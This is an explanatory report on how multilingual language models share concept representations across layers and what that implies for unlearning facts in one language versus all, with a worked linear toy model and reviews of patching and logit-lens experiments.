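# Shared Concept Representations in Multilingual Language Models and Where Unlearning Has to Act

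## Background: how a multilingual model is organised by depth, and what unlearning changes

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, a chosen piece of knowledge. Some of the demand comes from European data-protection rules, which let people request the deletion of their personal data, and some comes from developers who want to remove dangerous instructions from their models. Researchers have built and tested most unlearning methods in English, but a model that no longer gives a fact in English can often still give it in another language. Whether it can may depend on which part of the model the unlearning changed.

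### Layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. The standard design for this is the transformer, and Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give a compact account of it for Meta's Llama-2 models. Each token starts as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a correction to it, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and adds the correction on. The vector as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer:

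h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + F(h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1))

Here h(i, j) is the hidden state of token i after layer j, and F is the function that layer j computes. F first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then applies a feed-forward network to each token's vector separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the largest has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers.

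Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the weights inside each F persist. Changing the weights of layer 20 changes the hidden states from layer 20 upwards, but layers 1 to 19 process the same text exactly as before. Much of the argument about where to unlearn depends on this asymmetry.

A multilingual model trains on a mixture of languages, and every passage adjusts the same weights, so no layers are assigned to particular languages in advance. English made up almost 90% of Llama-2's training text and German 0.17%, which still came to about 3.4 billion tokens. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or whether there is a common core, and found internal features that English, French and Chinese share. A common core would help explain how a model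 can answer in German about things its training text covered mostly in English.

### The three-stage picture

The usual proposal is that a multilingual model divides its work by depth. Early layers process text in a language-specific form, middle layers represent meaning in a concept space shared across languages, and late layers turn that meaning into words of one language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers evidence that inputs with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states in the intermediate layers. Its name comes from a related idea in neuroscience, that a central hub joins up information from specialised regions of the brain. This account of multilingual models is a hypothesis, and it has stronger and weaker versions.

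Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a middle-layer hidden state, converting it straight into token probabilities. They gave Llama-2 tasks such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, with a jump in probability in the last five layers.

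Wendler and colleagues favour the interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, propose a stronger version, in which a model understands a query by converting it into English, reasons in English and then generates an answer in the original language. The weaker interpretation has held up better. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on text that ranged from 90% to 20% English, and one model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They broke each model's computation into features and measured how evenly each feature responded to the different languages. In the 12-layer models, sharing across languages rose towards the middle layers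 and then fell, and the model trained without English showed the same pattern. A 4-layer model did not, so a network apparently needs some depth before its layers divide the work this way.

The results above come from measuring hidden states. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed them instead. They took a sentence that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3, a 34-layer model from Google, copying at layer 16 switched the output into English, whether the copied state came from the right sentence or a random one. The right sentence began to matter at layer 17, which suggests that content had become available there. A specific target language other than English was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed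 the same order, with content becoming available at 44% and 59% of their depth.

The evidence for the last stage is weaker than for the other two. In all three models, Qian and Scherrer locate it using pairs of closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, and in Gemma the copied state changed the output language for those pairs in at most 12% of cases. The experiment also does not show where a fact is stored, which matters for unlearning. Content that becomes available at the last token in layer 17 may have been computed several layers earlier, at another token.

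Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in, using the average of its hidden states at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. The classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French also grouped more by language than by content, in the middle of the model as well as at the ends. The middle layers are therefore not language-agnostic, if that term means that information about the language has disappeared.

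But Harrasse and colleagues found their middle-layer rise in shared features in the same model. The two results are compatible, because a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for both a meaning that many languages share and a marker of the input language. Martins and Dunn accept that their results do not rule out shared concepts. Together, the results suggest that the middle layers share meaning across languages but still encode which language the input was in. Unlearning in the middle layers may therefore not reach every language automatically, since an update there could in principle depend on the marker and block a fact only when the question is in English.

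Zhao and colleagues identified the neurons that a model consistently relies on for one language and counted them in each layer. In the middle layers, the count fell in the attention part but stayed steady in the feed-forward part. This is another reason for caution, because if the feed-forward networks hold the facts, some facts may be stored in ways tied to particular languages, even in the layers where meaning looks most shared.

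### Unlearning and its yardstick

An unlearning problem starts with a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds content on which it must stay as good as before. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict aim of making the altered model nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. Much of the literature uses the word for almost any method that stops a model from giving certain answers, and this looser usage is too common to avoid. The strict definition is still useful for setting the target score on the forget set. The target is the score of a model that never saw that set, which need not be zero because such a model will sometimes guess right.

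For a large model almost nobody can afford the retraining that would supply this yardstick. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gets around the cost with invented facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the language model GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with birthplaces, genres, prizes and parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. No model can have met these people in its earlier training. The researchers then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, that is, trained them a little further on this small dataset. The overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete. (The 0.36 is probably not knowledge. The answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so even a wrong guess shares words with them.)

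The model then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. The reference is a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors, which takes little compute to train. Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities the two models assign to answers, as well as the answers they generate. For example, for a question about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author of historical fiction, they measure the probability of wrong answers, such as romance, relative to that of a reworded version of the right one. They repeat this for every question in the forget set, then use a statistical test to check whether the distribution of these ratios differs between the unlearned model and the reference model.

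None of the four methods tested did well. With two authors to forget, the test distinguished every unlearned model from the reference, even though a test on just 40 questions can easily miss a difference. With more authors to forget, some models passed the test but had become useless for other purposes, and some produced gibberish.

Models learn TOFU's facts in five passes over English question-answer pairs, whereas they learn ordinary knowledge from many texts over a long training run. It is unclear whether facts learned so quickly enter the shared concept space in the same way. This limitation matters more for multilingual work than for TOFU's original purpose.

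### The training objectives

Most unlearning methods train the model further with an unusual objective, and usually add a term that rewards it for staying the same on the retain set. A few of these objectives recur across methods.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct answers in the forget set less probable rather than more probable. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and the method can ruin the whole model.

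Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In unlearning, the preferred answer is some form of "I don't know" and the other is the correct answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO as its main method. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and instead fine-tuned on a hundred versions of "I do not know".

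Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected answer. For a question x with true answer y it minimises

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)])

where p is the current model's probability, p₀ the original model's, σ the logistic function and β a positive setting. Its first step is the same as gradient ascent's, but the steps shrink as the answer becomes less probable: with β at 1, once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, the step is about 18% of what gradient ascent would take. SimNPO is a simplified variant that drops the comparison with the original model and works from the answer's average log-probability per token.

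*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) describes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as steering the hidden states of forget examples towards random vectors, so that later layers receive noise instead of content. A second loss term limits how much the model changes on the retain examples.

Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO use a loss computed only from the model's output. With these methods, the optimiser determines which layers change unless the experimenter freezes part of the network, whereas RMU requires the experimenter to choose a layer.

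### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights in usable form, while suppression means that it is still there but the model does not express it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. The difference is hard to observe because in both cases the model fails to answer on an ordinary test.

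Researchers disagree on how to classify unlearning methods. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify them by intention, counting gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and "I don't know" training as suppression. Yoon and colleagues count gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because these methods only lower the probability of certain outputs. The second view seems closer to the truth, and Ren and colleagues concede that methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice suppress it. Supposedly forgotten answers have come back after a paraphrase of the question, after a little further training, and even after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. Quantisation cannot add a fact to a model, so in that last case the fact was still in the weights.

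Asking in another language is one more such test, and the result may depend on which layers unlearning changed. Xiang and colleagues argue that if unlearning acts mainly on the late layers that produce a particular language, the knowledge may survive in earlier layers and be recoverable through another language, whereas a change to the shared concept space would give a stronger guarantee. Even that would not ensure removal, because an update that scrambles a shared middle layer could stop the model from stating a fact in any language yet leave it intact in the weights of earlier layers. The questions are therefore where a change must act for a fact to be lost in every language, and whether the fact is then gone or only inaccessible.

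## What forgetting at each depth would predict: a worked example

Even if a language model stores a fact once, in a place that every language shares, unlearning the fact in English may not remove it in Korean. A surviving Korean answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has a separate Korean copy. A small linear model, constructed for illustration, shows why. Its numbers are neither experimental results nor estimates for real systems.

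### A fact stored in a matrix

Take Carmen Montenegro, the invented author of historical fiction. A question about her genre, put in language L, reaches the middle of the model as the vector

e_L = s + a_L

Here s is the meaning of the question, the same in every language, and a_L marks the language. The middle of the model is one matrix, which holds the fact:

W = v sᵀ

The vector v is the concept "historical fiction". To answer in language L, the model compares whatever W returns with a readout vector

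d_L = v + b_L

where b_L belongs to the words of that language. All the component vectors (s, v, and every a_L and b_L) have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the dot product of any two different ones is 0. The score for a question in language Q and an answer in language A is then

d_Aᵀ W e_Q = (d_A · v)(s · e_Q) = 1 × 1 = 1

for every pair of languages. A score of 1 means that the model gives the answer, and 0 means that it has nothing to go on.

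A matrix can hold many facts in this way. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* explains that each fact is stored by adding the product v kᵀ of a value v and a key k. Recall is exact if the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The idea dates from the early 1970s, and Meng, Bau and colleagues applied it to facts in language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL a thousand factual statements, scrambled the subject's name with noise, and restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 for the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, and feed-forward networks contributed far more there than attention did.

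Meng and colleagues then treated a feed-forward matrix in one middle layer as a store of keys and values and overwrote single associations in it, for example changing the Space Needle's location to Paris. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of rephrased prompts. This shows that a fact can be written into one middle layer, but not quite that the original fact was stored only there. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold it equally well.

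The split into shared and language-specific parts also has some support. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language, for example from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". When they did this at certain layers, the models often gave the English name of Germany's capital. The copied state therefore carried the request for a capital and the choice of English, while the country still came from the Spanish text. The researchers conclude that models represent the subject and relation largely independently of language, but extract the answer in a language-specific way.

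Other researchers split the hidden states directly into language and meaning. *DePass* (2025) trains a classifier to detect the language of each token in translated factual prompts, and treats everything at right angles to the classifier's directions as meaning. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) makes a similar split with a different technique. The *DePass* method imposes the right angles, so they are not evidence that models separate language from meaning this neatly.

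### Four places to intervene

The most direct change is to delete v sᵀ. W is then zero, and so is every score.

A change near the output might instead remove v from the English readout, leaving d_en = b_en. English answers then score b_en · v = 0, whatever language the question is in. The model can still answer an English question in Korean, because W still returns v and the Korean readout still includes v.

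A change near the input might remove s from the English encoding, leaving e_en = a_en. An English question then retrieves nothing, so it fails in every answer language, while a Korean question can still be answered in English.

Another option is to leave W unchanged and subtract v after W has retrieved it. The readout then receives v − v = 0, and the score in every language falls to 0. Adding v back restores every score to 1. Unlearning methods that act while the model is running resemble this case. For example, *MLLMEraser* (2025) steers hidden states at test time in models that handle images as well as text.

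| Change | English question, English answer | English question, Korean answer | Korean question, English answer | Korean question, Korean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete v sᵀ from W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove v from the English readout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove s from the English encoding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract v after retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed pairs in the middle two columns distinguish an output-side block from an input-side one. The block is on the output side if English answers fail whatever the question language, and on the input side if English questions fail whatever the answer language. An experiment that always asks and answers in the same language covers only the outer two columns, where both blocks give a 0 for English and a 1 for Korean. A fact stored separately for each language and deleted only in English would give the same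 two numbers.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, call a pairing of question and answer language a route, and they score mixed-language routes separately from single-language ones. Even testing every route can't distinguish deleting the fact from subtracting it after retrieval, because both produce a score of zero on every route.

### An update computed from English text

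In practice nobody knows s and v, so nobody can simply delete v sᵀ. Training on English forget examples works with e_en and d_en, which mix the shared parts with English ones. The English score d_enᵀ W e_en rises fastest when W moves in the direction d_en e_enᵀ, so a gradient step that lowers it is

W′ = W − η d_en e_enᵀ

where η is the step size. The score for a question in language Q and an answer in language A falls by

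η (d_A · d_en)(e_en · e_Q)

When both languages are English, each dot product is 2 (1 for the meaning and 1 for the language), and the score falls by 4η. Korean shares only the meaning, so each dot product is 1 and the score falls by η. At η = ¼, the English score reaches 0 while the Korean score is still 0.75, even though there was only one copy of the fact.

Multiplying out the new matrix shows what has happened to it:

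W′ = ¾ v sᵀ − ¼ v a_enᵀ − ¼ b_en sᵀ − ¼ b_en a_enᵀ

Three quarters of the original entry remain. The term with v a_enᵀ acts only on English questions, the term with b_en sᵀ only on English answers, and the last term only when both are English. Together they lower the English score from 0.75 to 0, by 0.25 each. Most of the forgetting in English is therefore suppression, even though the update changed the matrix that holds the fact. Acting at the right depth is not enough if the direction of the update is too specific to English.

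Editing methods in the style of Meng and colleagues run into a related problem. With no other facts to protect, their formula for making an English question return nothing reduces to

W′ = W − ½ v e_enᵀ

A Korean question then still retrieves half of v. The general cause, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), is that these methods build the whole update from the source language's own keys, values and statistics. How far an edit carries over should then depend on how similar the keys are. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) reports such a link for English and Catalan, where how well edits transfer is related to how the subject's name splits into tokens in each language.

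| Update computed from English | English question, English answer | English question, Korean answer | Korean question, English answer | Korean question, Korean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step with η = ¼ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Edit that makes the English question return nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forgetting transfers more between related languages. Suppose English and German share half of their language parts, so that a_en · a_de and b_en · b_de are both 0.5. Each dot product in the formula is then 1.5, and German's drop is 1.5² / 4, or 56%, of English's. Transfer increases with the similarity between the languages, even though the storage is the same as in the Korean case. Xiang and colleagues found the strongest transfer between languages that share both a family and a script, and *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tests whether transfer correlates with the typological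 distance between languages.

The overlap can differ between the input and output sides of a model. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) finds that the vectors for different languages become less similar with depth in Llama-3.1-8B. If English and German overlapped by 0.5 on the input side and not at all on the output side, German would fall 37.5% as much as English.

Using more languages for the unlearning also helps. If the update is the sum of the steps for k unrelated languages, each of those languages falls by 4η from its own term and by η from each of the other k − 1, which makes (k + 3)η. A held-out language falls by kη. The share that carries over is therefore

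k / (k + 3)

or 25% for one language, 50% for three and 75% for nine. It rises because the shared parts of the k steps add up, while the language parts point in different directions. It never reaches 100%.

An experiment by Skow and colleagues provides a rough check of the formula. They taught models invented facts in six languages, unlearned them in one, two or three, and measured how much access to the facts remained in the other languages. Averaged over nine combinations of model and language set, the remaining share was about 0.82, 0.59 and 0.36, while the formula gives 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50. The formula correctly predicts a decline, and its first two values are fairly close, but the measured share fell faster as more languages were unlearned. Adjusting the overlap does not fix this, since the value that yields 0.82 for one language yields about 0.6 for three.

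How much unlearning in one language affects the others depends heavily on which languages the model learned the fact in. If it learned the fact through English steps alone, so that W = c d_en e_enᵀ for some number c, then unlearning in English undoes the learning, and every language loses all it had gained. When Skow and colleagues taught facts in one language and unlearned them in that same language with SimNPO, routes wholly in other languages lost about 82% of their acquired access on average. When they taught the facts in six languages and unlearned them in one, also with SimNPO, the held-out languages lost about 18%. The two settings cover different languages, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide enough to justify checking, for any transfer figure, which languages the model first learned the facts in.

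### Two lessons for reading the experiments

Incomplete transfer does not prove separate storage. In fact the linear model makes a stronger point, which is that transfer from a gradient step may say nothing about storage at all. The score is linear in W, so subtracting η d_en e_enᵀ lowers it by the same amount whatever W contained. Replace the shared entry with one copy of the fact for each language:

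W = v a_enᵀ + v a_koᵀ

Every score is again 1 before the same English step. After it, English is again at 0 and Korean at 0.75. The experimenter measures the overlap between the two languages' representations, which is the same with one copy or two.

Traces of a fact that remain in other languages after unlearning don't show that each language stores a separate copy. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reasonably suggests that forgetting may transfer if languages express a fact through overlapping sets of parameters, and that incomplete alignment can leave traces in other languages. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) uses edits to investigate how far languages share their representation of knowledge, but an edit that fails to carry over to another language doesn't show separate copies either.

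A different intervention, removing s from the encoding of every question in all languages, would separate the two cases. Every score would drop to 0 if the languages share an entry, but no score would change if they have separate copies, because each copy responds to a language part.

Forgetting that transfers to every language does not prove that the fact was removed, because subtracting v after retrieval also suppresses the fact in every language. Testing more languages cannot distinguish removal from suppression, so the evidence has to come from inside the model or from attempts to recover the fact. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) looks inside the model. It restores components of the original model in the unlearned one and measures how much knowledge returns, to distinguish a change in the stored values from a change in how the model retrieves them.

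*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) takes the second approach, using networks in which each piece of knowledge is a logical clause. Erased clauses could return after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. During this fine-tuning, the weights moved along the same line as during the erasure, which suggests that the fine-tuning was largely reversing the erasure. The counterpart in the linear model is adding η d_en e_enᵀ back to W.

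### What the linear model leaves out

The clearest failure of the model as it stands is that English affects Korean exactly as much as Korean affects English. Something similar holds for real networks as long as training changes them only slightly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a training step on one example changes the prediction for another in proportion to a kernel, which measures how similarly the two predictions depend on the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the kernel as similarity in gradient space. In the linear model, the kernel is (d_A · d_en)(e_en · e_Q). *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out that influence in this regime is equal in both directions.

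Measured forgetting is not symmetric. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that the effect of one language on another does not predict the reverse effect, and Xiang and colleagues find that languages with more training text tend to be stronger sources. The linear model can fit this if the language parts differ in length. If a_en and b_en have length 0.5 and Korean's stay at 1, unlearning in English lowers Korean by 64% of English's own drop, whereas unlearning in Korean lowers English by only 25% of Korean's. In this model, a language whose representation lies closer to the shared part is the better one to unlearn in. This would fit the suggestion that the shared concepts lie closer to English, and English was the best single unlearning language in eight of the nine combinations that Skow and colleagues tried. But the adjustment was made after seeing the results, so the fit is weak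 evidence.

Scores also differ from probabilities. Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions in Roman letters, with the answers in the usual script throughout. In one example, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The linear model predicts half the drop in score when the answer language stays the same and the questions share only their meaning. One explanation is that when a model is confident, its score can fall considerably before its probability changes much. The example also shows that a_L can represent a script, and perhaps a phrasing, as well as a language.

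Recall in real models also involves more than one matrix. Fierro and colleagues repeated the noise-and-restore experiment on three multilingual models. Two showed the early site that Meng and colleagues had found at the subject's name, but XGLM did not. In all three, feed-forward networks and attention also mattered in the later layers. A deletion confined to one middle layer could therefore leave enough information in other layers for the model to answer.

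The order of the steps is uncertain too. In the linear model, concept retrieval comes before the choice of language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) supports that order, because the English and target-language answers both become much more likely in the middle layers before they diverge. But in experiments by Fierro and colleagues, information about the output language reached the last token just before the model extracted the answer. If extraction already depends on the language, a purely shared v may never be available to subtract.

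Finally, the model contains one fact, and its encoding and readout stay fixed while W changes. Ordinary unlearning adjusts many layers at once and has to protect the retain set, whose facts will not all have keys at right angles to s. The matrix v sᵀ also stores the fact in one direction only, from the author to her genre. Meng and colleagues report the same about their edits. Changing a model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about what the iconic landmark in Seattle is, so altering both takes two edits. An unlearning test that covers only one direction can therefore miss knowledge that remains in the other, in any language.

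## Swapping concepts between translation prompts: evidence for a shared concept space

The linear model in the previous section assumed that the hidden state for a question is a shared meaning plus a marker for the language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same assumption in real models, using single words instead of questions. They swapped hidden states between translation prompts to see whether the concept can change while the language stays fixed, and vice versa.

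### Copying a hidden state from one prompt into another

Their method is activation patching, which Qian and Scherrer also used. It copies hidden states from one run into another. If the output changes, the copied state carried information that the later layers use.

Dumas and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. In one pair of prompts, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then gives the German for "book" and stops at the quotation mark that opens the Italian answer. The target prompt has the same format but translates from French into Chinese, and the last word to translate is the French for "lemon". Without patching, the model continues the target prompt with the Chinese for "lemon". The researchers took the hidden state of the source prompt's final quotation mark after one layer and used it to replace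 the hidden state at the same place in the target run. They did this for each layer, over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copy | Most probable answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

When the state is copied at layers 12 to 16, the model answers with the Italian word for "lemon". The copied state already determines that the answer will be in Italian, but it does not yet contain "book", so the remaining layers take the concept "lemon" from the target prompt. The language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept does. Before layer 12, the last token seems to hold no information about the translation, since copying in a state from a prompt that paired random words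 in random languages did not make the translation worse.

This may be compatible with Qian and Scherrer's finding that models settle on a specific language other than English only late, though the two seem to conflict. In their Gemma experiments, the output switched early when the new language was a high-resource language in Latin script, which would include Italian. The late switches mostly involved other scripts or closely related languages. Dumas and colleagues also found a smaller "lemon in Italian" stage in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine language and concept closer to the same time.

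### Averaging a concept over several languages

Two hypotheses fit the pattern in Llama 2. The first is that concept and language are independent parts of the hidden state, so the model needs one decoder for each output language. The second is that every language has its own representation of "book", entangled with the language, so the model needs a translation circuit for each ordered pair of languages. Ten languages would require 10 decoders under the first hypothesis and 90 translation circuits under the second.

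To distinguish between the hypotheses, the researchers moved the patch to the French word for "lemon". They overwrote its hidden state from a chosen layer onward and left the final quotation mark unchanged, so the expected answer was still in Chinese. The replacement was either the hidden state from a single German–Italian prompt about "book" or the average of the states from five such prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages.

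| Patch on the French word | Independent parts predict | Entangled representations predict | Found in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language pair, from layers 0–15 | "book" in Chinese | "book" in Chinese | "book" in Chinese |
| Average of five pairs, from layers 0–15 | "book" in Chinese | A drop in the probability of "book" in Chinese | "book" in Chinese, more probable than with one pair |
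| Either, from layer 16 or later | "lemon" in Chinese | "lemon" in Chinese | "lemon" in Chinese |

The last row is the same under both hypotheses because, by layer 16, the model's representation at the quotation mark has begun to include information about the word, so patching after that is too late to change the output.

If concept and language are represented independently, averaging across languages keeps the concept at full strength and shrinks the language markers. In the linear model, five markers of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.45, while the shared part keeps its length of 1. If the representations are entangled, the average blends five different vectors, and translation should get worse. Translation improved in Llama 2 7B and in the five other models tested. Averaging over five different sets of worked examples for one language pair did not produce this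 gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. In a further experiment, the model wrote dictionary-style definitions of averaged concepts, and these were about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote from an ordinary prompt.

This is evidence against separate representations, but it does not quite rule them out. Suppose each language had its own vector for "book" and its own circuit leading to the Chinese word. Each circuit would receive a fifth of its usual input, and if the five outputs simply added up, the total would be as strong as before. Dumas and colleagues assume that the circuits would interfere with one another instead. That is plausible in a network with so many non-linear steps, but they do not show it. The number of circuits required may be the better argument against separate representations. German made up only a tiny share of Llama 2's training text,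 and the model seems unlikely to have learned a separate circuit for every pairing of languages that rare.

A weakness of the main experiment is that the averaged input languages included Chinese, which was also the language of the answer. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They also used 398 nouns, compared with about 100 in the earlier work, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. They patched EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. Even early in training, the patched model translated at least as well as the unpatched one for most language pairs.

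Körner and colleagues then had native speakers read the outputs, which showed that some of the improvement came from a better choice of word sense rather than a better representation of the concept. For example, the French "avocat" means both a lawyer and an avocado. Given the word itself, the model produced "avocado", and given the averaged state for the lawyer, it produced "attorney". Few languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages removes the ambiguity. The results still support a shared representation, because the sense that remains after averaging is the one the languages have in common.

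### English words in the middle layers

Dumas and colleagues were following up an earlier finding by Wendler and colleagues, that the middle layers of Llama 2 seem to contain English words even when the model is translating from French into Chinese. The evidence came from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix, U, to hidden states from earlier layers. This is possible because hidden states have the same size at every layer:

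P(t) ∝ exp(u_t · h_j)

Here h_j is the hidden state after layer j and u_t is the row of U for token t. A token gets a high probability if its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state.

Wendler and colleagues picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probability of each word directly. In the 80-layer Llama 2, English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words dominated in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and in most languages even when it only had to repeat a word. Chinese was the exception in the repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese words rose alongside that of the English ones. They suspect tokenisation is the reason, since all their Chinese words were single tokens but only 13% of their Russian ones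 were.

The logit lens shows only the part of a hidden state that lies along the rows of the unembedding matrix U, so it cannot establish that the model translates everything into English. Wendler and colleagues measured the size of that part, relative to how closely the rows align with one another. It stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. Much of what the middle layers hold is therefore not a word in any language, which is why the researchers prefer to speak of concepts that lie near English.

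The lens also shows only that a hidden state resembles an English word, not whether the later layers use that resemblance. Patching shows what they do use. Yet the averaging result is also compatible with an English pivot. If the model turned each German, Dutch or Russian word for "book" into an internal English "book", the five hidden states would agree and their average would work very well. Dumas and colleagues show that languages probably share a representation, but their experiment doesn't establish how closely that representation is tied to English.

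### Is the shared space neutral?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared concept space is centred on English. They moved from single words to open-ended text, had each of four models write 720 sentences, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four, so the percentage seems to depend partly on the training mixture. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for articles and prepositions.

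Their other main evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a topic such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. They reason that if the space were neutral, vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

That doesn't quite follow, because a model that has read far more English may have a less noisy version of the same shared direction in English. Körner and colleagues found that when the output was Chinese or Russian, hidden states averaged over languages other than English did as well as English ones, or better. The comparison favours the average, which drew on up to 42 language pairs, compared with one English pair, but it suggests that English loses much of its advantage once the noise is lower. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought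 in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) also supports Dumas and colleagues' view, with experiments on individual neurons. Harrasse and colleagues found the same shared middle layers in a model they had trained on no English, so sharing doesn't require English.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the computation into features and followed how these activated one another. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together they activated a feature for largeness, which later features turned into a word in the right language.

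The researchers then changed one part of the prompt's representation at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning. This is more direct evidence than averaging, because the researchers could see the same features active in each language. Still, the synonym swap needed features at six times their normal strength, which is well outside ordinary operation. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 substantially influenced the answer in all three.

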